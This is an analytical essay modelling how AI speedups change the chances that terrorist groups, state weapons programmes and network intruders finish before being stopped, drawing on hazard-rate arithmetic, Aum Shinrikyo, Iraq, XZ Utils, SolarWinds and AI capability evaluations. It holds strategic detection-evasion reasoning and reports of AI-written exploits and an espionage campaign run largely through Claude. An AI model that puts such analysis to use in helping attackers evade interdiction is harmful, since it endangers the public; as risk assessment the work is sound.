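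This is evidence against a constant rate, but it cannot show how fast the danger of arrest rises, because Kaplan counts both arrests and attacks as endings. A plot may become more likely to end over time simply because it is closer to completion. Still, 28 of the 35 plots he originally identified ended in arrest. He does not include plots that fizzled out, so the data don't measure attrition.

If the hazard rises over time, the value of AI's speedup depends on why it rises. It may rise with the age of the effort, for example because the police slowly collect clues. If the hazard rate starts at zero and grows steadily so that a six-year effort again has a 22% chance of surviving, a one-year effort has a 96% chance. Speed is then even more valuable than at a constant hazard, because the group finishes while the hazard is still low. But the hazard may instead rise because the later stages of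 the work are more conspicuous. A group that speeds up every stage equally reaches those stages sooner and passes through them faster, so a one-year effort has a 78% chance of surviving, the same as at a constant hazard.

AI is unlikely to speed up every stage of a project equally, and which stage it shortens can matter more than the total time it saves. Suppose a project consists of five quiet years of study and design, with a hazard rate of 0.05 per year, followed by a year of buying, recruiting and testing, with a hazard rate of 1.25. Its chance of surviving is 22%. If AI cuts the quiet stage to six months, the chance rises only to 28%. If AI instead cuts the final year to six months, the chance rises to 42%, even though this saves four years less.

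Hazards also differ between groups, which makes averages misleading. Suppose half of all groups are careless, with a hazard rate of 1 a year, and half are careful, with a rate of 0.05. Cutting the work from six years to one then raises the overall chance of survival from 37% to 66%, a factor of 1.8. Using the average rate of 0.525 would give a factor of about 14. Nearly all the groups that survive six years are careful ones, and they had much less to gain from speed.

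### The cost of haste

Working faster may also attract attention. Ten unusual orders in one year may look more suspicious than the same ten spread over six years, and heavier traffic from a compromised computer may stand out. People in a hurry also make mistakes. The hazard rate and the risk per act could therefore both rise when AI shortens the work.

For risks that depend on time, speed helps as long as the hazard rate rises by a smaller factor than the pace. If a group works six times faster and its hazard rate triples from 0.25 to 0.75 a year, its chance of surviving rises from 22% to 47%. If the hazard rate also rises sixfold, the chance stays at 22%.

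A group has less room to hurry when each act carries its own risk. In the mixed example with 30 acts, finishing in one year instead of six raised the group's chance of success from 5% to 17%. But if hurrying raises the risk of each act from 5% to 8%, the one-year chance falls to 6%. If the risk per act rises above about 9%, the group would do better to take the full six years.

AI can shorten an effort without making anyone hurry. A group that gets a correct answer in an hour instead of a month saves time without doing anything conspicuous. Haste is dangerous mainly in steps that other people can see.

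### Fewer acts, fewer people and more care

AI can also reduce the number of risky steps. If it helps the group get something right the first time, they may need fewer purchases, tests and questions to outsiders. The table shows the chance of surviving in the mixed example, with a hazard rate of 0.25 a year and a 5% risk for each act.

| Length of effort | 30 risky acts | 15 risky acts |
|---|---|---|
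| Six years | 5% | 10% |
| One year | 17% | 36% |

Halving the number of acts doubles the group's chance even if the work still takes six years. If AI also cuts the work to one year, the chance rises to more than seven times its original value. The same AI assistance may well reduce both the time and the number of acts, so an assessor who measures only the time saved would miss the effect of having fewer acts.

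Each member also adds risk, because anyone may talk, leave or make a mistake. Suppose a group of ten faces a hazard rate of 0.05 a year from outside and another 0.02 for each member, for a total of 0.25. If AI does the work of six members, the rate falls to 0.13, and the group's chance of lasting six years rises from 22% to 46%, even though the work takes just as long. In practice, a smaller group might work more slowly, or AI might replace people the group would otherwise have had to recruit at considerable risk.

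An attacker can also use the time he saves to be more careful. Intruders at a guarded site already have to choose between speed and care, and the planning software that Matter describes lets the analyst choose between force, stealth and deceit, each with its own delays and chances of detection. Cutting six years of work to one could let an attacker with limited money prepare each step instead of taking shortcuts.

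Suppose AI would let the group finish in one year, but the group takes two and uses the extra time to reduce the risk of each of its 30 acts from 5% to 2%. Its chance of surviving is 33%, about twice its chance if it finished in one year. If the group spends all the saved time on caution and takes the full six years, its chance of surviving is 12%, compared with 5% without AI. An observer would see a project of the usual length and might conclude that AI had not accelerated it.

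Where all the risk comes from acts, speed alone doesn't help the group, but using the time saved to take the same extra care raises the chance from 21% to 55%. How much an attacker can gain depends on whether more preparation makes the dangerous steps safer, and some purchases will attract attention however long the buyer prepares.

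## How long weapons programmes, armed groups and intrusions last, and what ends them

The hazard rate of 0.25 a year in the earlier examples was invented. Armed groups that survive their first year have mostly faced a lower rate, and so have the state weapons programmes that historians know about. Intrusions into computer networks vary far more in length. Defenders find many of them within days, but some have lasted five years.

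### Armed groups

Researchers long repeated an estimate that 90% of terrorist groups last less than a year. It comes from a 1992 encyclopedia article by the political scientist David Rapoport, who wrote before any global data set existed and qualified the figure with "perhaps". Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked it against the eight largest data sets, which together cover 1968 to 2013. The share of groups that lasted a year or less ranged from 25% to 74% and averaged 52%.

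The range is wide because researchers disagree about what a group is. The three largest data sets, with more than 2,000 groups each, start from a database of attacks and have some of the highest failure rates. They probably include more small, short-lived groups, but Phillips warns that they may also count aliases and cells of larger groups. The database also includes attacks by drug cartels. The three data sets with the lowest failure rates contain about 600 groups each and may omit short-lived groups. Without those three, the average rises to 68%, still well below 90%.

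Groups that survive their first year are a better guide to patient attackers than groups that don't, since a group that breaks up after one bombing would not have spent six years on a weapon. In four of the data sets, 35%, 58%, 62% and 78% of the groups that survived their first year ended before their tenth. If the hazard rate is constant over those nine years, the lowest figure implies a rate of about 0.05 a year and the highest about 0.17. These rates are rough because the counts include groups founded too recently to have reached ten years.

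They also cover endings of every kind. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) shows how many were the work of the police, using 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. It dates a group's start from the first sign that the group existed and was committed to violence, and its end from the first evidence that it no longer existed or had given up terrorism. By 2006, 244 groups were still active and 404 had ended.

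| What ended the group | Groups | Share of the 404 |
|---|---|---|
| Members left for other violent groups or formed new ones | 136 | 34% |
| A turn to non-violent politics | 114 | 28% |
| Police and intelligence work | 107 | 26% |
| Victory | 27 | 7% |
| Military force | 20 | 5% |

Jones and Libicki's main percentages exclude groups that splintered, because the members carried on with terrorism elsewhere. With those groups excluded, policing accounts for 40% of endings. Splintering matters more for a weapons project, because a team that scatters may lose its equipment and specialists even if every member stays violent.

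Police and armies together account for 31% of the 404 endings. The overall hazard rate in this data set is about 0.11 a year after the first year. If the mix of causes is the same for young and old groups, interdiction contributes only about 0.03 of that. The rest comes from various kinds of attrition, apart from the few groups that won. Interdiction and attrition are hard to separate, however. Jones and Libicki point out that pressure from the security forces can make terrorism too dangerous to continue even when nobody is caught, and they describe a West German militant who gave up partly because he was tired of being on the run.

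A group's chance of ending also depends on its size and type. Bigger groups tend to last longer, although this may be partly because a group that lasts has more time to recruit. Policing often ended groups with fewer than 1,000 members but almost never larger ones. Only 32% of religious groups had ended by 2006, compared with 62% of all groups, and the gap remains among groups founded at about the same time.

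All these figures describe how long groups last, but a weapons project inside a group can end much sooner. The leaders may lose interest, or a police raid may destroy the laboratory but leave the group intact. The group's hazard rate is therefore closer to a minimum for the project's hazard rate than to an estimate of it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

A group can keep growing while its weapons programme falters, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. By 1995 it had money, scientists and about 10,000 members in Japan, but its weapons work had repeatedly stopped and started. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed that work in *Aum Shinrikyo* with the help of former insiders, some of them on death row.

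Aum Shinrikyo began its biological programme in 1990, after its leader, Shoko Asahara, and his candidates suffered a humiliating defeat in a parliamentary election. Within months, members were driving lorries around Tokyo and spraying what they had made at an airport, the parliament and other targets, but nobody fell ill. That autumn, the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but the cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed biological work in 1992 and made more attacks in 1993, which also failed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* cites a newspaper investigation that counted at least nine biological attacks, all unsuccessful.

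A faster biological programme would almost certainly have failed sooner, because the cult was near a low ceiling, in the sense used earlier. It had time to produce its material and release it repeatedly, but the material didn't work. Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and thinks that if the cult had overcome the first obstacle, several others would have stopped it. Danzig and colleagues add two organisational causes. Asahara kept the work secret by confining most of it to a small circle of senior members, which cut the programme off from people with better skills. The cult's strict hierarchy also gave money and authority to people badly placed to judge the science.

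The chemical programme, by contrast, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice, and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The cult could make a nerve agent in its laboratories, but Danzig and colleagues conclude that its purpose-built factory never reached full production. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and a participant in the weapons work, told them that the cult would have reached mass production with a few more years.

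Early in 1995, the police learned that members of Aum Shinrikyō had abducted a man in Tokyo, and they prepared to raid the cult's buildings. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that the cult's leader, Asahara, heard of the likely raid on 18 March and ordered an attack, probably to cause chaos and prevent it. His followers attacked the subway on 20 March, and the police searched 25 of the cult's sites on 22 March. By the middle of May, they had arrested more than 200 members, including Asahara. Jones and Libicki consider the cult to have been finished as a terrorist organisation by 1997.

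If Nakagawa was right, speed would have mattered a great deal. The chemical effort ran from 1990 to 1995, with a long interruption. If "a few more years" means three, mass production would have taken about eight years in all, and working 1.6 times faster throughout would have brought it forward to the month of the raids. But Nakagawa may have been wrong. The project had already disappointed its leaders several times, and nobody can check his estimate.

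The episode also complicates the idea of interdiction, because the prospect of a raid set off the attack. If the police had moved without warning, the cult might not have attacked the subway. But the cult had two days to prepare the attack and used whatever it could make in that time. An attacker who is close to being caught may choose a smaller attack now over a larger one later, and an attacker who works faster has more to use at that point.

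One final police operation in about five years gives the cult a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, but a single event is statistically compatible with anything from about 0.005 to 1.1. Most of the risk came from particular acts and how the police happened to respond to them, and only some from the passing of time. In 1989, members murdered a lawyer and his wife and baby, and left a cult badge in the flat. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the biological releases, and the police took samples, which nobody tested until after the subway attack. Strong legal protection for religious bodies made the police reluctant to interfere. Then an abduction that had nothing to do with chemistry led to an operation by thousands of officers.

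But even weak policing slowed the cult. Danzig and colleagues find that occasional investigations, and ones the cult merely expected, greatly hindered the weapons work. The 1990 scare is the clearest example, although it can't explain the whole gap before 1992, since Bleek attributes the restart mainly to Asahara's whims.

### State weapons programmes

Police stopped Aum Shinrikyo, but a state can protect a project from its own police. Foreign attack, sanctions, inspection, a change of government or the state's inability to do the work can still end the project.

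| Programme | Years | What ended it | Would speed have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | 1981–1991 | War, then international inspectors | Quite possibly |
| Iraq, biological | 1985–1991 | The same war and inspectors | No, it had filled weapons by the end of 1990 |
| South Africa, Project Coast (chemical and biological) | 1981 to about 1993 | The government's own decision | Probably not |
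| Libya, nuclear | about 1970–2003 | An agreement with Britain and the United States | Doubtful |
| Soviet Union, biological (later phase) | 1973–1992 | The collapse of the state and an order from its successor | No, it had weapons for most of this time |

Iraq's nuclear programme comes closest to the six-year team in the opening example. In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid turned a loosely organised interest in nuclear weapons into a determined secret programme, so the attack may have started the effort as well as delayed it. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It then began a crash effort to make a single weapon from reactor fuel it already owned, but the air war started in January 1991, before it had finished.

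Estimates made after the war differ, but many put Iraq within a few years of a weapon. Saving three or four years in ten might therefore have given it one before the bombing began. But a state's hazard rate depends partly on its own foreign policy, and Iraq chose when to invade Kuwait. A government that knew its bomb was two years away could have waited, and the war that ended the programme would not have started when it did.

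Iraq's biological programme had already filled its weapons when the same war began, but Iraq did not use them. It presumably held back because it feared the response, and a faster programme would not have removed that fear.

Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya sought a nuclear weapon for some thirty years, and in the 1990s it tried to speed up the work by buying equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It had the money but not enough engineers who could get the machines working, and much of the equipment was still in crates when Libya gave up the programme in December 2003. Western governments had seized a shipment of parts that October, after secret talks about ending the programme had begun in the spring. The seizure may have hastened the end, but the programme was already struggling.

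Project Coast ran for about twelve years under South Africa's apartheid government. It produced poisons for killing individual opponents, but it is not known to have produced a biological weapon for mass casualties. The government closed it as apartheid was ending. The programme had faced little risk of being stopped from outside, and its managers do not seem to have been trying to finish before anyone else.

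In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares several of these programmes with the large Soviet and American ones, and argues that equipment, published knowledge and time do not explain their results well. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit: people acquire it through practice and pass it on by working side by side. A programme therefore needs a stable team, managers who understand the science, and conditions in which specialists can talk to one another. Secrecy damages all of these because it separates specialists and makes recruitment difficult. Soviet scientists struggled to repeat at one site what colleagues had achieved at another, even though their programme employed tens of thousands of people and they had almost no fear of it being shut down.

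Her argument weakens the common inference that a programme closed after twelve years would have succeeded in about fifteen. If the real obstacle was a bad manager or a team that never shared its results, the programme might have needed forty years, or might never have succeeded. Interdiction did not cause such programmes to fail, and working faster would have saved few of them.

Organisation and time are linked, because a badly run laboratory repeats its mistakes and each repetition takes months. For years, outside observers may be unable to tell a programme that is progressing slowly from one that can't get much further. The Soviet programme eventually got past many of its difficulties because nobody interrupted it for two decades. A weaker state with the same difficulties and a yearly risk of being bombed would have needed either better management or a way to finish sooner.

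The five programmes in the table lasted a combined 80 years or so, and outside pressure was at least partly responsible for ending three of them. That gives a hazard rate from interdiction of roughly 0.04 a year. This figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because five famous cases are not a representative sample and two of the three endings came from the same war. Counting all five endings, whatever their cause, gives a rate of about 0.06 a year.

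### Intrusions

A computer intrusion has two periods. The intruder first has to get usable access, which may take months or years of preparation. He then has to remain undetected inside the system until he has done what he came for. The risk of detection is usually slight in the first period and comes mostly in the second.

The attempt to compromise XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, was almost all preparation. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to the volunteer who maintained the tool. Other accounts, probably also false, complained that the volunteer was too slow and pressed him to share control. By early 2024, Jia Tan could publish new versions, and in February released one with a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later because logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer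 than they should. By then, the altered version had reached test releases of Linux and was perhaps a month away from some widely used stable ones.

More than two years of work therefore ended within weeks of becoming dangerous. Working faster would have brought the release forward, but it would not have made the five weeks after it any safer. The two years before it carried little risk, because sending useful improvements to a free software project gives nobody a reason to report it to the police. The attacker needed cleaner code more than he needed time. But he may have faced a deadline, because developers were planning a change to other software that would have made the hidden access useless. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker hurried to get ahead of that change. If so, an attacker who had been ready six months earlier could have tested his work properly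 before releasing it.

The intruders who attacked SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, finished before they were discovered. They were inside the company by September 2019, and from March 2020 SolarWinds was sending customers updates that contained the intruders' code. About 18,000 organisations installed one. The intruders, whom the American government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, chose around a hundred companies and nine federal agencies for closer attention. In June 2020 they removed their code from SolarWinds's own systems, presumably to make it harder to find. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December, while investigating a break-in to its own network.

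The preparation took at least six months, and the intruders then went undetected for almost nine. A spy gains something every week he stays, so he doesn't need to reach a single point of completion before he is caught. If the date of discovery had stayed the same, faster preparation would have given the intruders more weeks of reading other people's mail, but the operation succeeded without it.

In February 2024, American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States and its allies link to the Chinese state, had kept its access to some victims for at least five years, in networks that support services such as energy, water and transport. The agencies believe that the group is there to disrupt those services in a crisis or a war. It broke in long ago and is waiting for an order that may never come, and a defender might evict it at any point during that wait.

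Such an attacker stays inside a power company's systems for years because he can't count on getting back in when the crisis starts. If he could rebuild his access in a few days, he could leave, wait outside at no risk, and return when needed. That speed would cut his exposure from years to days, even if he could do nothing new to the company once inside.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the median "dwell time", the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, in its yearly *M-Trends* report. The 2025 edition gives a median of 11 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. At a constant hazard, a median of 11 days corresponds to a discovery rate of about 23 a year, nearly a hundred times the rate in the invented examples.

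That rate is a poor guide to how long a patient intruder will last. An attacker facing it would have practically no chance of lasting a year, and Volt Typhoon lasted five. One reason for the difference is that many short intrusions end because the attacker has finished. Criminals who lock a company's files reveal themselves when they demand a ransom, and Mandiant's median dwell time for intrusions revealed by the attacker was five days. In those cases, dwell time depends on the speed of the attack as well as the skill of the defenders. A fall in the median can therefore mean that defenders have improved or that attackers need less time, which have opposite implications.

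The median also combines careless and careful intruders, as in the earlier example of two kinds of group. Half of the intrusions lasted longer than 11 days, but we can't tell from the median whether the longest lasted three months or five years. Intrusions by state-backed attackers who care about staying hidden belong in that longer half, and any single hazard rate for them is a guess.

### What these rates imply for speed

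Applying the formula for survival at a constant hazard to the rough rates above shows how much an attacker would gain if AI cut six years of work to one.

| Hazard rate taken from | Rate per year | Survives six years | Survives one year | Chance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five state programmes, outside causes | 0.04 | 79% | 96% | 1.2 |
| Armed groups after the first year, lowest estimate | 0.05 | 74% | 95% | 1.3 |
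| Armed groups after the first year, highest estimate | 0.17 | 36% | 84% | 2.3 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | 0.2 | 30% | 82% | 2.7 |

These gains are smaller than the factor of 3.5 in the invented example. For the known state programmes, saving five years would have raised the chance of surviving by about a fifth, and several of them would still have failed for lack of competence. There is more reason to worry about speed with a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had talent and money but operated where the police could act against it.

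The averages also hide sudden changes. Iraq's nuclear programme ran for nine years with little interference until war interrupted it. Aum Shinrikyo went from near impunity to mass arrests in a few weeks. An attacker in such a position does not know his deadline. Most time savings would not have let him meet it, but a few would have determined whether he succeeded.

All of these rates come from efforts that eventually became known, and the missing efforts bias them in different directions. Many people must have planned an attack, argued for a month and given up without appearing in any database. Counting them would raise the hazard from attrition, especially early on. The data on armed groups also begin at the first public sign of violence, so they may omit a group that spent three years quietly preparing and was caught before its first attack.

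Hidden successes have the opposite effect. An intrusion that nobody has discovered has no recorded dwell time, and it may be the most successful kind. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before its president disclosed them in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected the programme for years but had not stopped it. Western governments greatly underestimated the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Programmes that were bombed, bargained away or raided are easier to find than programmes that succeeded in secret, so the hazard for a careful state may be even lower than 0.04 a year.

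## Which parts of a long effort AI shortens

The gains in survival above assume that AI cuts six years of work to one. Even if AI could do some of that work instantly, that part would have to account for at least five of the six years. AI systems can read, plan, write code and analyse results very quickly, but they can't make a delivery arrive sooner or an experiment finish early. How much they shorten a long effort depends on how much of it they can speed up, and on whether anything else was waiting for that work.

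### The critical path

Suppose a share f of a project's time goes on work that AI makes s times faster, while everything else keeps its pace. If the project originally took a time T, it now takes

T' = T(1 − f + f/s)

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law when it applies to a program that can only partly be sped up. If AI makes half of a six-year effort ten times faster, that half shrinks from three years to 0.3. If the other half is physical work that takes as long as before, 3.3 years remain. At the hazard rate of 0.25 a year used earlier, the attacker's chance of surviving to completion roughly doubles, from 22% to 44%.

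| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Length if that work goes ten times faster | Survives | Length if that work takes no time | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 years | 29% | 4.8 years | 30% |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 44% | 3.0 years | 47% |
| 80% | 1.7 years | 66% | 1.2 years | 74% |

Once half of the work goes ten times faster, making that half instantaneous adds only three percentage points, while extending the tenfold speedup to 80% of the work adds 22. A patient attacker therefore gains more from AI that helps with more kinds of tasks than from AI that does the same tasks even faster.

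The formula applies to steps that follow one another, but in most projects some steps run side by side. The *critical path* is the chain of steps that sets the total duration. Suppose the six-year team spends three years on study and design while colleagues take two years to recruit staff and fit out a laboratory, and then spends three years on experiments. AI again makes the study ten times faster, but the experiments still have to wait two years for the laboratory, so speeding up the study further would save no time. The project takes five years instead of 3.3, and its chance of surviving is 29% instead of 44%.

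The gain is also smaller if AI speeds up the safer half of the work, as in the earlier example of quiet and conspicuous stages. If the hazard rate is 0.05 a year in that half and 0.45 in the other, the chance of surviving rises only from 22% to 26%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Mythos Preview describes a partial speedup in the company's own research. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI. The answers varied widely and averaged about fourfold. Yet Anthropic estimates that this productivity gain speeds up its overall progress less than twofold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

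Anthropic used a different calculation, but the formula gives similar results if about half of the time is spent on work that AI speeds up. Making that half four times faster makes the whole 1.6 times faster, and making it forty times faster makes the whole just under twice as fast. Laboratory work could similarly limit the speedup in a weapons project. The fourfold figure is also only the employees' own estimate.

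### Weeks of reading in one session

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, to rate from 0 to 4 how much Mythos Preview would help somebody develop a weapon capable of catastrophic harm. A 0 means nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and a 2 means specific information that saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 is like getting rare insights from a world-leading one. The median score was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

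The experts said that the model could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into a single session. Several found that it helped most in the fields they knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people find it hard to spot mistakes outside their own field.

These scores are judgements by people who tried the model. Nobody recorded how long the same reading took without AI, so a score of 2 can't be converted into weeks saved. The scores also mix the two kinds of help. Summarising papers that an expert would have read anyway saves him time. Filling a gap in a neighbouring field may save him the search for a colleague, or it may give him something he would never have found.

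Even if AI does save weeks of reading, the effect on a six-year project depends on how often the team has to read. If three months of study at the start shrink to almost nothing, the chance of surviving rises from 22% to 24%. But if the team meets twenty setbacks and each sends it back to the literature for five weeks, AI could save nearly two years, and the chance would rise to 36%. Reading delays the project only when laboratory work has to wait for it, so a team that can run other experiments in the meantime gains less.

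The experts also noticed weaknesses that could slow a team down. The model tended to suggest over-engineered approaches when simple ones would work. It presented speculation as confidently as fact, and it elaborated on flawed ideas instead of challenging them. One evaluator said that some of its technical suggestions would have guaranteed failure. If each use of the model saves three weeks of reading, but one time in five its advice leads to an experiment that fails after four months, the average loss per use is about three and a half weeks, and the team would have been faster without it. An experienced team would reject many of the bad suggestions, so the saving may be larger for experts than for novices.

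Anthropic draws a similar distinction. It thinks the model gives limited help to groups that could not otherwise develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. Anthropic is uncertain how much the model would accelerate groups that already have the expertise. The ratings suggest that AI saves experts some time, but they don't show how much sooner a patient attacker would finish a whole project.

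### Two days of design, weeks of testing

Protein design shows more clearly how laboratory work limits the time saved. A *binder* is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many medicines do. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets, and two outside companies made and tested the proteins. For 14 of the targets, at least one design worked.

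The models did the design work in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. Anthropic compares this with the weeks or months that a specialist has traditionally needed for each target, but specialists who use software that predicts which proteins will bind now need only days, often weeks. The models used the same kind of software, so compared with a well-equipped specialist today, they saved days or weeks, not months. Working this fast also took a lot of computing power. A session on a single target could use up to 2,500 hours of processor time, or about a hundred high-end chips running for a day.

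Testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. If design and testing each take four weeks, a round lasts eight weeks. Cutting design to two days shortens the round to just over four weeks, and even instant design could not shorten it to less than four.

Better designs can save laboratory time too, because fewer of them fail. According to Anthropic, 10% to 15% of designs usually work in projects of this kind, compared with 23% to 35% of those from the Claude models. Suppose a small laboratory can test only five designs at a time and needs one that works. If each design has a 10% chance of working, a round has a 41% chance of at least one success, and the laboratory needs 2.4 rounds on average. If each has a 35% chance, a round succeeds 88% of the time, and the average falls to 1.1. Each test would take as long as before, but fewer rounds and faster design work would together cut the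 total from about 20 weeks to about five.

That calculation treats all targets as equally difficult, but the success rate was as high as 90% for some targets, while all 90 designs for one particularly difficult protein failed. A laboratory working on that protein would have gone through repeated rounds of design, and faster design would only have made the next failure come sooner.

Most of the benefit in this study was time saved, because specialists can design binders without Claude. Two results suggest that the models may also have enabled success that specialists would not have had alone. One model produced binders for a target that several expert groups have struggled with, and some designs bound more tightly than the best published ones. But Anthropic gave the models long instructions on how to design proteins, so the study does not show what a novice could have achieved. Anthropic was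 also testing its own product, although the outside tests make the success rates more reliable than the comparison with human working times.

In the same document, Anthropic describes a task where most of the saving came from avoiding a wait. Claude analysed the raw measurements from a routine chemical sample in under 25 minutes, while the contract laboratory's finished report arrived four days after its first measurement, a normal delay. A chemist typically needs only half an hour to an hour for the analysis, and this laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two measurements. A team that sends samples away one at a time and needs each result before it can continue could therefore save days per sample, but a team with its own chemist and no backlog would save very little.

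### Exploits written in hours

Computer intrusions involve much less physical work. An *exploit* is a program that uses a flaw in software to gain access or control, and writing one can take an expert weeks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. The paper makes this comparison in a single sentence, without giving the number of testers or identifying the exploits. The testers estimated the time rather than doing the work themselves. Like the other Anthropic studies, this one comes from the company that sells the model.

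In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, timed Mythos Preview on a more specific task: writing exploits for flaws that software companies had already repaired. Attackers can use a repair to locate the flaw, then attack computers that still have it. Given 18 repairs to the Firefox browser, the model produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about twelve hours. It also produced eight exploits from 21 repairs to Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. In both tests, it failed on more than half of the flaws.

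The evidence on human attackers is weaker. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws, and they mention WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. These figures show how long defenders used to have, but not how many weeks of work AI saves, because attackers may have spent most of that time on other work. The people behind WannaCry did not even have to write the exploit, since a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published one a month before the program spread.

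Even a large saving of time on exploits may not shorten the whole operation much. Xiao and colleagues consider exploit writing the step that a shortage of experts has delayed most, but an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The exploits in their tests would also not be enough on their own, because they tested one component of Firefox in isolation and the Windows exploits work only for somebody who already has limited access to the computer. The person behind the XZ Utils attack spent more than two years gaining a volunteer's trust, so writing code faster would have saved him little time. Volt Typhoon has spent years waiting inside its victims' networks, and how long its operation takes depends on international politics.

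Speed can matter much more when defenders are updating their systems. One of Microsoft's automatic services typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's computers. If an attacker needs thirty days to write an exploit, nearly every computer is safe by the time it is ready. He can try again with each month's updates, but he will be too late every time. If AI cuts the work to one day, he can attack while most of the computers are still vulnerable.

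Saving 29 days lets this attacker succeed where he would otherwise fail. Working longer would not make up for the lost time, because every update forces him to start over. By the definition used earlier, AI has newly enabled his success, at least if he has no other way in. The same attacker would have succeeded without AI against a hospital or a factory that takes years to update its equipment, so in that case AI only saves him time. A test of the model alone could not distinguish these cases, because they differ in how quickly the victim installs updates.

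Some evidence also suggests that AI enables people without security training to do this work. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Presumably, few of them could have done this in a reasonable time without the model. But they were professional engineers at the company that built it, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how often such attempts failed.

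Carlini and colleagues also expect AI to weaken some defences more than others. Many protections make an attack tedious but not impossible, and an AI system can work through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers. These protections gain time for defenders, and AI takes some of that time away. Protections that completely block a type of attack should hold up better.

### A simulated attack of twenty hours

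The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI can carry out a long attack on a company's network. Its simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take human professionals about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

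The result shows that AI can do most or all of the work, but not how much time it would save. The 20 hours are AISI's own estimate, and AISI measured the models' progress by the amount of text they processed, not by elapsed time. The simulation was also easier than a real attack because the model started inside a network that nobody defended, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

Still, suppose that a human intruder spreads the 20 hours over three days and that AI needs three hours. Mandiant's median of 11 days implied a discovery rate of about 23 a year. At that rate, the chance that he is discovered while working falls from 17% to 1%. His chance of finishing rises from 83% to 99%, a real but modest gain. If the risk comes mainly from individual acts, as it does where every step can trigger an alarm, working faster may not help him at all.

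Twenty hours is also a small part of the operations that patient attackers run. The SolarWinds intruders spent at least six months on preparation, and saving a few days in the middle would have made little difference unless the rest of the operation was waiting on that work. The separate tasks that AISI uses to track progress are shorter still. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI has timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

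However, the range of tasks AI can complete is growing quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. In the formula, both f and s are rising, and the increase in f matters more for a long project. But these tasks are still much shorter than a six-month operation, which also depends on people making choices and waiting for others to act.

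### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-backed group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

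Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. The company bases the estimate on the number and pace of the requests it received, and outsiders cannot check it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that critics in the security industry were sceptical of the figure.

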